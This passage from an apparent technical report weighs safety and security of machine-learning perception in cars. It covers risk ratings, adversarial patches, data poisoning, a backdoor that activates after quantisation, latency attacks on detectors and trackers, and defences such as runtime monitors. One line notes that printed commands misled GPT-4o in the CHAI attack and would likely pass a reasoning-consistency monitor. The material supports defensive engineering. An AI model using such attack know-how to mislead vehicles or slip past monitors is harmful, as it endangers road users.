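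Abouelnaga and Jakobs show how much the rating scheme can affect the result. They analysed false speed-limit messages that slow down other vehicles, using two schemes, EVITA and HEAVENS. EVITA keeps a separate risk level for each kind of harm, and its safety risk ranged from R1 to R5 on a scale up to R7+, depending on the attack path. HEAVENS combines all kinds of harm into one impact rating, which was "major". Safety contributed only 10 of the 210 weighted points behind that rating, and financial and operational harm contributed the rest. A safety engineer who saw only "major" could easily misread it.

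The false sign also casts doubt on the HARA's C2 rating, which depends on the driver noticing that the car is going too fast. The driver sees the same sign and may believe it. A forgotten roadworks sign could mislead both the car and the driver in the same way, without an attacker. The safety engineers should therefore consider C3, which would raise the result to ASIL D.

One countermeasure would be to let a sign lower the target speed at any time but raise it only when the limit stored in the car's digital map matches. Dede and colleagues recommend comparing signs with map data. This rule would stop both the copied sign and an accidental misreading, unless the map is also wrong. However, the car would stay slow after a real increase in the limit until its map is updated or the driver confirms the change. An attacker could also still slow cars with a false low limit.

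### Attackers choose the situation

Exposure in a HARA measures how often drivers encounter a situation in ordinary use. Suppose the engineers treat the crowded street outside a school at closing time as a separate situation, and most drivers encounter it only a few times a year. Its exposure is then E2, and the same hazard scores 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, or ASIL A. But an attacker can put the false sign outside the school just before closing time, so that every passing car encounters this rare situation.

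Faults in the car's internal network raise the same problem. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022) notes that such a network very rarely fails by chance, but an attacker with access can easily block it.

It makes sense to keep exposure as a frequency for accidental causes and to assess attacks in the TARA, which has no exposure rating. If engineers instead assigned E4 to every situation an attacker might create, many hazards would move towards the top ASIL, and the grading would no longer help them set priorities. They would also have to apply strict measures against random faults that remain rare.

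Methods that weight each scenario by its probability face a similar difficulty. *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models* (Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues, 2020) combines the likelihood of a scenario with the estimated damage from the model's output, and includes adversarial inputs. Weather records can show how often a camera will encounter fog, but no comparable record exists for how often someone will put up a false sign.

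### Feasibility ratings for learned components

A TARA has its own weakness, because its feasibility ratings depend on what attackers know at the time. Suppose someone wants to make a speed limit sign that people read as 50 but the car classifies as 80. The first attacker might need up to six months (17 points), expert skills (6), an easy window of opportunity (1) and specialised equipment in the form of a test car (4). The total of 28 means very low feasibility, and the risk value is 2.

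Then someone publishes a pattern that works on this car. A layman can print it within a week, so the total falls to 2 and the risk value rises to 5, although the car has not changed.

Breier and Hou found the same gap between the first attacker and later ones for attacks on chips. Disturbing a start-up check with an electromagnetic pulse scores 27 points for the first attacker but only 11 for someone who repeats the attack and owns the car or buys a spare part. The points scale widens the gap because it assigns 4 points to an elapsed time of up to a month but 17 to one of up to six months.

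One proposal is to rate each attack from the start as if the attacker were repeating a method someone else had already worked out, and to give the design no credit for resistance until there is evidence for it. A written argument is enough when the impact is low. The proposal requires test results when the impact is at least major and a successful attack could spread to other cars or defeat a central protection such as secure boot. It also requires reopening a rating whenever someone publishes an attack on the same family of components.

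Their method covers hardware, and they say that sensor spoofing needs its own interpretation of feasibility. The principle still applies well to learned components. A carmaker should claim that adversarial patterns are hard to use against its sign recognition only after testing the actual car with published attacks. Such tests can also prevent overly pessimistic ratings, since published methods mostly failed when Wang and colleagues tried them on commercial cars. A published method is therefore less of a threat than a published pattern shown to work on a particular car.

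The effort an attack requires can also be hard to express as a single rating. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, measured a poisoning attack on a network that classifies German road signs. Poisoning half of the training images reduced accuracy from 94% to 6%. The attack took 21 steps and about 17 minutes, and it used 9% of the processor's capacity and 8.1 gigabytes of graphics memory. They found no sound way to combine these figures into one value. The figures also leave out the main obstacle for a real attacker, which is first getting access to half of the carmaker's training data.

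### Conflicts between safety and security measures

*Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) recommends comparing safety and security measures while engineers are still writing the requirements, because some measures conflict and others duplicate each other. Three conflicts matter particularly for a car with machine learning components.

Arsalan Mosenia's doctoral dissertation, *Addressing Security and Privacy Challenges in Internet of Things* (2018), describes an attack called DISASTER, which tricks a safety mechanism into treating a normal situation as an emergency. If a car stops whenever its camera and map disagree, an attacker could halt it in a motorway lane with a single false sign. Giving safety priority over security doesn't settle this conflict, because the unnecessary stop is dangerous too.

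Engineers can resolve it by including the unnecessary stop as a hazard in the HARA and a damage scenario in the TARA, then matching the strength of the reaction to the evidence. A speed-limit sign never justifies hard braking. If the car decelerates at no more than 1 m/s² in response to a sign, slowing from 120 to 80 km/h takes at least 11 seconds, which gives the driver and the traffic behind time to react. Braking for an obstacle needs a separate rule, because a delay there could kill someone.

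Authenticating messages takes time. An attacker inside the car's network could send a false speed limit without putting up a fake road sign. To prevent this, the sender can attach an authentication code, a short value calculated from the message and a secret key, and the receiver can reject messages with a wrong code. If this takes 2 milliseconds, a car at 120 km/h travels about 7 centimetres during the delay, which hardly matters for a speed limit. The delay could be much longer if many messages have to wait for the same security chip.

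Engineers should include the longest possible delay in the time budget for each safety function. They also have to specify what happens when a message's authentication code is wrong. The car can ignore a doubtful speed limit and keep the last valid one for a while, but a brake controller that receives no valid messages needs a fallback.

Checking software signatures can also delay start-up. If the computer reads its software at 500 megabytes a second, checking the signature of a 2-gigabyte package takes at least four seconds. The car can check and start the braking software first, and keep automatic speed adaptation switched off until the perception model has passed its check.

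After someone publishes a working attack on a model that recognises traffic signs, cars remain exposed until the model is replaced. However, a model that is retrained hastily and not revalidated might resist the attack but miss genuine signs, which would create a new hazard across the whole fleet. The carmaker can avoid choosing between these risks by preparing a restricted mode in advance, in which the car still displays the speed limit but no longer changes its speed automatically. Engineers can validate this mode before the first car is sold and switch to it within days, while the new model goes through full testing. Drivers lose automatic speed adjustment in the meantime, so the carmaker should compare that loss with the risk of the attack.

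### Three approaches to joint analysis

The simplest approach is to keep the HARA and TARA separate and have the teams exchange results at fixed points. *SaSeVAL* traces the link between the two analyses to Part 2 of ISO 26262. Some companies go further and derive one analysis from the other. *Technical Report* (2022), a paper on automating vehicle threat analysis, describes how engineers at Bosch derived parts of the TARA from the results of the HARA. This approach suits the existing standards and lets specialists use familiar methods. But a threat analysis derived only from known hazards will repeat any gaps in the HARA.

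Other methods combine safety and security in shared tables. *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (2017) reviews seven joint methods, including SAHARA, which starts with an ordinary HARA. Engineers then list threats and rate each one by the resources and know-how it requires and by how critical it is. Threats above a set criticality go back to the safety team. SAHARA is quick, but *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) points out that it starts from individual components and their failures. In the copied-sign attack, the camera takes a sharp picture, the network reads the sign correctly and the controller follows the limit. Because every component works as designed, a table of component failures could easily miss the attack.

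System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) handles such cases better. Engineers draw a diagram of what controls what, then look for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances. For the speed function, one such command is to raise the target speed when the true limit is lower. They then list all its possible causes, accidental and deliberate together, including a false sign, a misreading, an outdated map and a forged message.

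STPA-Sec, a security version of STPA, has existed since 2013. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) reports that an automotive case study found significant limitations in it. The extension STPA-SafeSec adds guidance on how attacks can cause dangerous commands. Researchers have also applied STPA to learned functions, and *UniSTPA* (2025) extends it to end-to-end driving.

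STPA alone does not produce an ASIL or a risk value, so engineers who use it still need the HARA and the TARA. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) combines STPA with a HARA for this reason. For a function like automatic speed adaptation, it is probably most practical to find the causes with STPA, rate them separately in the HARA and the TARA, and cross-check the results.

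Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, tried a joint workflow on a camera-based perception module. They defined the module once, then carried out a HARA and a TARA in parallel for five weaknesses of neural networks. They found that the same weakness can appear in both analyses. For example, if a network takes too long to compute, the car may brake too late, and an attacker could slow the network further with flickering lights. For adversarial inputs, they chose controllability class C3 in the HARA because a highly automated car has no driver to fall back on. In the TARA, they assigned a high risk to a sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road.

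The feasibility ratings are the weakest part of this trial. Pavlitska and colleagues justified them briefly instead of scoring the five factors. They rated the sticker as medium because the attacker needs to be physically close, although a sticker with a known pattern would probably rate high under the points method. They rated poisoning the training data as high because injecting images is easy, but it is easy only for an attacker who can access the carmaker's dataset.

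## Compute and energy limits and the price of robustness

After engineers rank the attacks on a car, they need defences that its existing computer can run. Most ways of making a neural network harder to deceive need more computing time or memory, or reduce its accuracy.

### The budget of a driving computer

NVIDIA's Orin chip runs in production cars and, on the Jetson AGX Orin board, in several of the experiments below. NVIDIA rates the board at up to 275 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with a memory bandwidth of 205 gigabytes per second and a power draw of 15 to 60 watts. Its successor, the Jetson AGX Thor (2025), reaches about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second at 40 to 130 watts, with a memory bandwidth of 273 gigabytes per second. Computing speed has grown almost fourfold but bandwidth by only a third, so a defence that reads a lot of extra data gains little from the newer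 chip.

The advertised speeds apply only when half of the network's weights are zero, in a regular pattern that the chip can skip. Without that pattern, the Orin board peaks at about 138 trillion operations per second. Suppose eight cameras each deliver 30 images a second and the perception model needs 100 billion operations per image, or 24 trillion per second in total. If the model runs at 30% of that peak, it takes up 58% of the available time, which leaves too little for a second model of the same size.

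Nearly all the electrical power turns into heat, which the computer must get rid of even after the car has stood in the summer sun. A chip that gets too hot lowers its clock speed, which slows every computation, so engineers have to plan for the speed of a hot chip.

The computer's power use also reduces an electric car's range. A computer that draws P watts in a car moving at v km/h uses P/v watt-hours per kilometre. If the car otherwise needs 150 watt-hours per kilometre, a 60-watt computer reduces its range by about 1% at an average of 30 km/h. A complete automated-driving system with several chips, many sensors and cooling might draw 500 watts, which would reduce the range by 10% in town at 30 km/h and by about 3% at 100 km/h.

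### From camera frame to brake command

Time is usually the tightest limit. The following budget uses plausible values for a camera that takes 30 images a second and a tracker that accepts an object after six detections in a row, the value that Jia and colleagues cite:

| Step | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Wait for the next image, at worst | 33 |
| Exposure and readout | 25 |
| Image processing and transfer | 10 |
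| Detector | 20 |
| Tracker | 5 |
| Five more images to confirm the object | 167 |
| Planning | 30 |
| Message to the brakes | 10 |
| Total | 300 |

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 12 metres to stop, so full braking must begin within 0.93 seconds. If the perception software stalls just as the pedestrian appears, the fault-tolerant time interval is roughly those 0.93 seconds. The brakes might need 0.2 seconds to build up pressure, which leaves 0.73 seconds to issue the braking command. The chain above takes 0.30 seconds, so the car has 0.43 seconds to spare.

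A small delay can reduce that margin by much more than its own length. The detector and tracker together take 25 of the 33 milliseconds between images. If they share one processor, a defence that adds 5 milliseconds still fits, but one that adds 10 does not, and the computer can then process only every second image. Confirming the pedestrian then takes 333 milliseconds instead of 167, the wait for the next image doubles, and the total rises by 210 milliseconds to 510.

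Language models far exceed such a budget. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tested four of them in Talk2Drive, an open-source system that turns a driver's spoken requests into control commands. Some outputs arrived in under 0.1 seconds, but some of the models that do better on other tasks took many seconds. Feakins and colleagues treat this delay as a matter for ISO 21448 because it occurs without a malfunction. Limited memory bandwidth partly explains why such models are hard to run in the car. A model with 7 billion 8-bit weights has to read about 7 gigabytes for every word fragment it produces, which takes at least 34 milliseconds on the Orin board, so an answer of 50 fragments takes at least 1.7 seconds.

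Security software uses the same limited computing power and energy. Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI*, warn that strong encryption can overload a small vehicle controller until it misses deadlines. They describe SEDAN, a scheme that adapts the protection of each message to its importance and met all safety-critical deadlines in tests on data from a Chevrolet Camaro. Security can sometimes improve with less computation. TENET, a network that detects intrusions in a car's message traffic, has 94.6% fewer parameters than an earlier one, runs in about half the time and detects more attacks.

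### Compressed networks under attack

Developers compress networks to fit the compute and energy limits, mainly in three ways. Pruning removes the weights that contribute least, but it saves time only if the chip can skip the removed weights. Quantisation from 32 to 8 bits cuts the memory for the weights by three quarters. Developers can quantise a finished network or simulate the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. In distillation, a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one. If the large network rates an image as 90% pedestrian and 8% cyclist, the small one learns from both numbers, which contain more information than the label "pedestrian".

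Earlier studies reported that compression made networks harder to attack, made them easier to attack, or had no effect. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, found that it made no difference in networks that classify brain signals. They compared 32-bit networks with versions pruned by half, quantised after training, or quantised during training. Under a gradient attack, the accuracy of one network stayed between 22% and 24% in all four versions. Cars use much larger networks and different data, so the figures do not transfer, but the design of the experiment helps explain why other results conflict.

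One cause of the conflict is how the attacker computes the gradient. Rounding turns a smooth curve into steps, and the slope on a flat step is zero. A simple gradient search therefore finds no useful direction, even though harmful changes still exist. Rehman and Shafique avoided this problem by attacking a simulated quantised network through which gradients can pass. They then confirmed that the version deployed with NVIDIA's software gave the same predictions in 95% to 98% of cases. Without this precaution, researchers can mistake a failed search for a robust network.

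Rounding a network's internal values also does little to weaken an attack. Suppose the network rounds to steps of 0.02 and the attacker shifts a value by 0.004. The rounded value stays the same in four cases out of five and jumps by a full 0.02 in the fifth, so the average shift is still 0.004. When the network adds up thousands of such values, the total shift is almost the same as it would be without rounding.

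Studies also differ in what they hold constant. Rehman and Shafique examined only compression that preserved accuracy, but heavy pruning can damage a network in ways that change its behaviour under attack. Some methods, such as *S2AP* (2025), prune explicitly for robustness, so their results are weak evidence about ordinary pruning. Results also depend on the type of attack. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) proposes a separate defence against patches for quantised networks, which suggests that low precision alone does not stop them. In distillation, a small network trained only on ordinary images gets no information about how the large one responds to adversarial examples.

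A carmaker should therefore assume that compression won't improve robustness and may reduce it, and should test the compressed network itself against attacks before release. Tests on the original network alone can miss threats such as the backdoor described in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), which has almost no effect at 32 bits and works only after quantisation to 8 bits.

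### Adversarial training

The most direct way to make a network resist adversarial examples is to train it on them. Instead of minimising the loss on unaltered images, the developer looks for the weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: E[ maximise over δ: L(f(x + δ), y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The inner problem is to find the most harmful change an attacker could make to each image. The outer problem is to adjust the weights so that even this change does little damage. Training alternates between the two, computing new attacks after each weight update.

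Adversarial training is slow because every step of the inner search needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, as does every update of the weights. With four attack steps per update, training takes about five times as long as standard training, and this extra time is needed again whenever the carmaker retrains the model.

Robust networks also tend to need more capacity. In 2017, Madry and colleagues adversarially trained an image classifier on small photographs, then repeated the training with layers ten times as wide. Accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3% on normal images but only from 43.7% to 45.8% under attack. Layers ten times as wide can contain up to a hundred times as many weights, far more than a car's fixed computer can handle.

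If the network keeps its size, adversarial training adds no computation in the car, but accuracy on normal images falls. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, measured this for Underload, a form of adversarial training against attacks that flood a detector with false objects. Their score, mAP50, runs from 0 to 100 and counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. On Berkeley DeepDrive, a public collection of driving images, they found:

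| Detector | Normal images, ordinary → Underload | Under the Overload attack, ordinary → Underload |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny | 30.4 → 18.3 | 0.4 → 16.8 |
| YOLOv5s | 50.7 → 34.6 | 4.7 → 26.5 |
| YOLOv8s | 53.4 → 39.3 | 5.7 → 36.0 |

The loss was much smaller on everyday photographs, where YOLOv5s's score fell from 73.3 to 68.9. Road scenes contain small objects and a lot of background, which probably makes it harder to suppress false objects without losing real ones.

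These losses are severe for a car. By the average score alone, the adversarially trained YOLOv5s beats the ordinary one only if the attacker alters more than 42% of all images. Nearly all driving happens without an attacker, so protection against a rare attack does not justify missing more pedestrians every day. The average score, however, ignores the delay that the attack causes, which is the main reason for this defence. Even so, a developer who wants to use adversarial training in a perception model should have to show that it does not worsen pedestrian detection on normal roads.

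Adversarial training may also make a network more sensitive to faults in its stored weights. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) reports this for weights stuck at zero, while pruning had little effect. The evidence comes from a three-layer network for handwritten digits, and the results varied widely between runs. If larger networks behave the same way, using adversarial training to defend against printed patterns would increase the need for memory checks.

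### Randomised smoothing and its price

Adversarial training offers no guarantee, because a better search may still find a harmful change. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its usual form in 2019, does give one. The computer adds random noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer. If the most frequent class has probability p₁, the runner-up has probability p₂ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the answer cannot change for any alteration whose total length is below

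R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With p₁ = 0.99, p₂ = 0.01 and σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the radius R is 0.58.

The computer can only estimate these probabilities by sampling, and a large radius requires many samples. The usual number is 100,000. At 10 milliseconds per pass through the network, one image takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. At 60 watts, the computation uses 60 kilojoules, enough energy to drive an electric car 110 metres.

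Fewer samples give a weaker certificate. If every noisy copy gets the same answer, 100,000 passes certify a radius of 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence, and 100 passes certify 1.5σ. Even 100 passes take one second. Only three passes fit between two images of a 30 Hz camera, and certifying any radius at this confidence takes at least ten.

The certified radius is also too small to cover the attacks that matter on the road. With σ = 0.25, the largest radius that 100,000 passes can certify is about 0.95. A faint change of 0.008 to each of 3 million pixel values has a length of 14. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes all three colour values by 0.5 has a length of 43. Stronger noise would enlarge the radius, but it would also obscure pedestrians in the image.

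Certificates for patches require less computation because a patch covers only a small area. The computer makes several copies of the image and blacks out a different region in each, so that at least one mask covers the whole patch. The detector can then find the object in that copy, provided the mask leaves enough of it visible. In 2023, Xiang and colleagues presented ObjectSeeker, which applies this idea to patches that hide objects. They report a performance loss of about 1% on normal images and certified robustness 10 to 40 percentage points higher than with the previous method. The certificate does not cover patches that create false objects.

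With 36 masked copies at 10 milliseconds each, such a check takes 0.36 seconds. That is too slow for emergency braking, but a car usually sees a speed-limit sign for a second or two before it has to react. Checking one image a second would take 36% of the processor's time, and checking only the part of the image around a detected sign would take less. For fixed signs, the system can also compare the current image with earlier pictures of the same place. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes a majority vote over historical street images and stopped every attack in its own evaluation. The method needs stored images or a connection, and it cannot help with pedestrians.

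### Inputs that make the detector work longer

An energy-latency attack uses an input that forces the system to do extra work, which some attackers use to make the correct answer arrive too late. In object detection, the usual target is non-maximum suppression (NMS). A detector typically proposes several overlapping boxes for the same object, and NMS keeps the most confident one and deletes the rest. A simple version compares the boxes in pairs, so n boxes need up to n(n − 1)/2 comparisons.

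*Phantom Sponges* introduced a single fixed pattern of pixel changes that slows detection on many images. *Overload* (2023) raises the confidence of individual boxes regardless of their position, so that thousands of false boxes reach NMS. Groundswell, a later attack described in the survey, increased the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000. The number of possible comparisons rose from about 5,000 to 180 million, but the total time on a desktop graphics card rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds because the card makes many comparisons in parallel.

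Embedded boards have less capacity to handle such attacks. Wang, Wang and colleagues measured 13 images a second (77 milliseconds each) under attack on a Jetson Orin NX, a smaller relative of the AGX Orin, compared with 43 (23 milliseconds each) after Underload training.

Monteuuis and colleagues (2025), in *Latency NMS Attacks*, doubt that such attacks matter in practice. They tested four of them on seven hardware platforms and found that the patterns did not transfer between versions or sizes of the YOLO detector. But 8-bit quantisation did not stop Overload. They also calculated that NMS on a GPU could not exceed a time limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds, because each model caps the number of boxes it passes on. On a CPU, YOLOv5's cap of 25,000 boxes still allowed delays of 2 seconds, while YOLOv8's cap of 8,000 kept them below half a second.

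The two findings are compatible because 77 milliseconds per image exceeds a 33-millisecond limit but not a 100-millisecond one. Whether the attack matters depends on how much delay the rest of the car can tolerate. An attacker would also need to know the exact detector.

Trackers are a more promising target for attackers because objects found in one image add to the work on the next. A tracker compares each detection with every object it already follows. The SlowTrack attack creates false objects and keeps them in the tracker's list, so the list grows even if the system limits the number of detections per image. With at most 500 detections per image and a tracker that remembers objects for 30 images, the list could in principle reach 15,000 objects.

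Newer detectors such as YOLOv10 do without NMS, but this only moves the problem. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, attacked three such detectors on a Jetson AGX Orin. Detection took as long as before, but the false objects slowed the tracker behind it. They limited the change to each pixel value to 8 of 255 brightness steps, which is hard to see, and then to 32 steps as a stress test. The results below are for YOLOv10 with two common trackers, next to measurements of SlowTrack on the same type of board from Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, and the survey:

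| Attack | Tracker | Slowdown | Missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowTrack | ByteTrack | Tracking 43 times slower (3.27 → 139.90 ms) | 100% at a 50 ms limit |
| TrackFlood, 8 steps | ByteTrack | Detection and tracking 1.47 times slower | None at 33 ms |
| TrackFlood, 32 steps | ByteTrack | 6.90 times slower | 62% at 33 ms |
| TrackFlood, 32 steps | OC-SORT | 13.54 times slower | 100% at 33 ms |

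The original SlowTrack experiment reported a 454-fold slowdown for the same stage, about ten times the figure on the Orin board. The slowdown factor evidently depends as much on the test system as on the attack. Missed deadlines also depend on how much spare time the system has. One combination of detector and tracker in the TrackFlood tests was already too slow for the board, so it missed 70% of its deadlines under a change of 4 steps that slowed it by only 1%.

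All the attacks in the table changed the pixels digitally, so the attacker would need access to the camera's data. Other researchers have used light from a projector. According to the survey, one such attack, DetStorm, caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds, and another led to collisions in 97% of simulated runs. If cars share sensor data, an attacker can also slow a car's processing by sending false messages from another vehicle. The survey cites delays of more than 3 seconds per image for one such system on a real vehicle testbed.

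The extra energy these attacks use matters less in a car than in a battery-powered sensor. Doubling the power of a car's 60-watt computer for an hour would reduce its range by about 400 metres. The attacks matter more for networks that save time by doing less work on easy images, such as those that stop after a few layers once their confidence score is high enough. An attacker can remove this saving, so engineers must allow time for the full network to run on every image. The same applies to supernetworks.

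### How a missed deadline becomes a hazard

A slower stage causes a missed deadline only if the rest of the system has too little slack. In their survey, Gu and colleagues give a simple condition. If the pipeline normally takes time T, the attacked stage accounts for a share f of it, and the deadline is D, then the system misses the deadline when the stage becomes slower by more than a factor of

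1 + (D/T − 1)/f.

In the budget above, detection and tracking take 25 of the 33 milliseconds available, and the tracker accounts for 5 of those 25. If the tracker takes more than about 2.7 times as long, or just over 13 milliseconds, detection and tracking together exceed the budget.

If tracking took 140 milliseconds, as in the SlowTrack measurement, the computer would finish one image every 160 milliseconds. Confirming the pedestrian would take 800 milliseconds instead of 167, and the brake command would come after about 1.2 seconds. The car would begin to brake less than 6 metres before the pedestrian and hit them at about 37 km/h. Without the attack, it would have stopped 6 metres short.

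This calculation assumes that the tracker still follows the pedestrian correctly. In the SlowTrack measurement, MOTA, a standard score for tracking accuracy, fell from 57.2 to 1.1, so the car might never confirm the pedestrian. In the original simulation with Baidu's Apollo software, SlowTrack led to a crash in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks.

### Limits on work and time

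The most reliable protection against overload is a fixed limit on the work per image. The limit works without recognising an attack, so an attacker cannot evade it by disguising the attack. It must take effect before the computationally heavy step. Monteuuis and colleagues lowered a YOLO detector's maximum number of output detections from 300 to 10, and the false objects almost disappeared. But the software applies this limit after NMS, so NMS still processes every box. The limit does reduce the number of new detections that reach the tracker.

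TrackShield limits the number of objects and detections the tracker compares at each step, with a cap that normal traffic exceeds in only 1% of cases. When the counts look abnormal, it also stops adding new objects to the list and deletes doubtful ones. Gu and colleagues used counts rather than measured times because a hot or busy chip would trigger an alarm based on timing. Under the SlowTrack attack, the cap alone reduced tracking time from 139.90 to 12.62 milliseconds, and the full system reduced it to 6.27. Missed deadlines fell from 100% to 0.7%.

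TrackShield protects only the comparisons. In a test with a tracker that also analyses each object's appearance before comparing, that analysis still took almost 11 seconds. TrackShield also does not prevent most of the attack's damage to tracking accuracy, and nobody has tested it against an attacker who adapts to it.

Any limit can also discard real objects. In the TrackFlood tests, a cap of ten detections per image almost eliminated the slowdown of one detector but kept only 42% of its normal detections. Systems with such a cap usually keep the detections with the highest confidence scores, and Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker could make false objects score higher than real ones. A car could instead reserve part of the limit for objects in or near its path. The false objects would then mainly displace distant cars and roadside clutter, although an attacker could try to fill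 the reserved part as well.

Filters that clean the image before detection may stop working once attackers prepare for them. In tests by Monteuuis and colleagues, ordinary JPEG compression removed nearly all false boxes from three of the four attacks on one detector, but none of the attackers had prepared for it. In a different system, which decides whether to send an image to a remote server, attackers who did prepare defeated all twelve simple filters that researchers tried, including JPEG.

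A watchdog timer protects against overload that these limits fail to prevent. It is a separate circuit that counts down and triggers a reaction unless the software restarts the count in time. The software should restart the count only after delivering a result from a recent image, because a program can keep running while its tracker is stuck. The planner should also reject any object list that is too old.

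In the pedestrian example, the watchdog might react after 0.1 seconds. If a simpler braking function takes 0.3 seconds to decide and the brakes take 0.2 seconds, the total of 0.6 seconds fits within the 0.93 seconds available. Restarting the perception computer could take several seconds, so the simpler function must already be running. The reaction must also be safe if an attacker triggers the watchdog.

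Engineers need to set these limits for the whole chain, because an input can keep every stage just below its limit and still make the total time too long. The maximum times of all stages on a hot chip must therefore add up to no more than the budget. Gu and colleagues found no defence that researchers had tested all the way from the camera to the car's behaviour.

The table compares the defences per image. The energy figures assume that the computer draws 60 watts during the added time. At that power, one normal pass of 10 milliseconds uses 0.6 joules.

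| Defence | Added inference time | Added memory | Added energy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, same network size | None | None | None | YOLOv5s lost 16 points on normal driving images |
| Adversarial training, larger network | Grows with the network | Grows with the network | Grows with the network | May not fit the installed computer |
| Randomised smoothing, 100,000 passes | 17 minutes | Little if passes run in turn | 60,000 joules | Certificate too small for stickers |
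| Randomised smoothing, 100 passes | 1 second | Little if passes run in turn | 60 joules | Even smaller certificate |
| Masking against patches, 36 copies | 0.36 seconds | Little if copies run in turn | 22 joules | Too slow for emergency braking |
| Cap on detections before tracking | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Discards real objects in dense traffic |
| TrackShield | 1.0 to 1.2 milliseconds | Small counters and buffers | Up to 0.07 joules | About one point of tracking accuracy in normal use |
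| Watchdog timer | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none | Needs a fallback that is already running |

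## Monitors and redundancy around the model

A watchdog timer detects late results but not wrong ones. To catch wrong results, carmakers can add a runtime monitor, a separate function that checks a learned component's inputs or outputs while the car drives. They can also add redundancy, a second way of doing the same job.

### A complex function and a simple checker

In a common design, a complex function proposes what the car should do, and a simpler one checks the proposal and can override it. *Savvy* (2024) describes an early version called Simplex. A high-performance controller runs the system while the system stays safe, and a supervisor switches to a simpler, well-verified controller when it does not. The design can tolerate errors in the high-performance controller if the supervisor detects them in time.

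*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lane-keeping function that steers hard out of its lane. A driver cannot control this, so the hazard requires an ASIL D safety mechanism. A limit on the steering force is enough, and engineers can verify it without complex perception. Within the limit, the car can still leave its lane, but slowly enough for the driver to correct it.

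The limit works because the danger can be detected from the command alone. When a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, no command is unusual, so the checker needs its own perception to detect that somebody is in the way. This perception can be simpler than the main system's because it only has to detect something in the car's path, not tell a pedestrian from a cyclist.

BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which Werling and colleagues helped to develop, has such checks. It drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away from the road. A main channel combines data from all sensors and plans a comfortable path. Three further channels, one each for camera, radar and lidar, check whether the car is keeping a safe distance. For a stationary obstacle, the simplest form of that distance is

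d = v·t + v²/2a,

where v is the car's speed, t the system's delay and a the braking. At 60 km/h, with a delay of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², it is about 28 metres, plus a margin for measurement errors. If at least two of the three channels find a violation, the car switches to a safe fallback path.

### Physical plausibility and agreement between sensors

The simplest checks use physical limits. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, an attack added 38 metres to the measured distance of the car ahead. If that error appeared between two images of a 30 Hz camera, the car would seem to have moved at more than 1,100 metres per second, and a simple comparison would expose the error. If the attacker added the error gradually over ten seconds, however, the car would seem to pull away only 3.8 metres per second faster than it really did, which is plausible.

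Engineers can also check the planned path. *SafetyNet* (2021) describes a learned planner with a fallback layer that rejects any path that leaves the road, comes too close to other road users or requires impossible steering. In simulation, the layer reduced collisions by 95%, but overly passive driving rose by 29.5%.

Some newer driving models write out their reasoning before they plan a path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that check whether the path matches the reasoning, for instance to catch a path that continues when the reasoning calls for a stop. A version with fixed rules needs only 2.1 milliseconds on one processor core but was the least accurate. Such monitors would probably miss the CHAI attack, which uses printed commands, because GPT-4o's action there matched its mistaken conclusion that it was safe to move.

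Comparing sensors can expose errors that look plausible in one sensor's data alone. If the camera shows an empty road and the lidar detects an obstacle, at least one of them is wrong. Two sensors are not enough to determine which, so BMW uses three. A digital map can serve as another source for fixed objects such as speed-limit signs, but not for pedestrians. Comparing sensors is the most expensive kind of check because each sensor needs its own perception software.

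Feeding several sensors into one network does not provide the same protection. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models that combine camera and radar data. Blurring or distorting the camera image severely degraded the models' results, even though the radar data was intact. Attacks on the radar data had smaller effects. The paper attributes this to the models' strong reliance on the detailed camera image and recommends explicit consistency checks between the sensors.

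### Unfamiliar inputs and missed objects

Monitors can also look for inputs unlike those the model usually handles. Some examine the image itself. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) describes a small network that estimates how badly the camera image has deteriorated. It processes about 440 images a second on a graphics processor. The network could warn of a dirty lens, but it might miss an adversarial sticker, because a sharp picture of one may show no deterioration.

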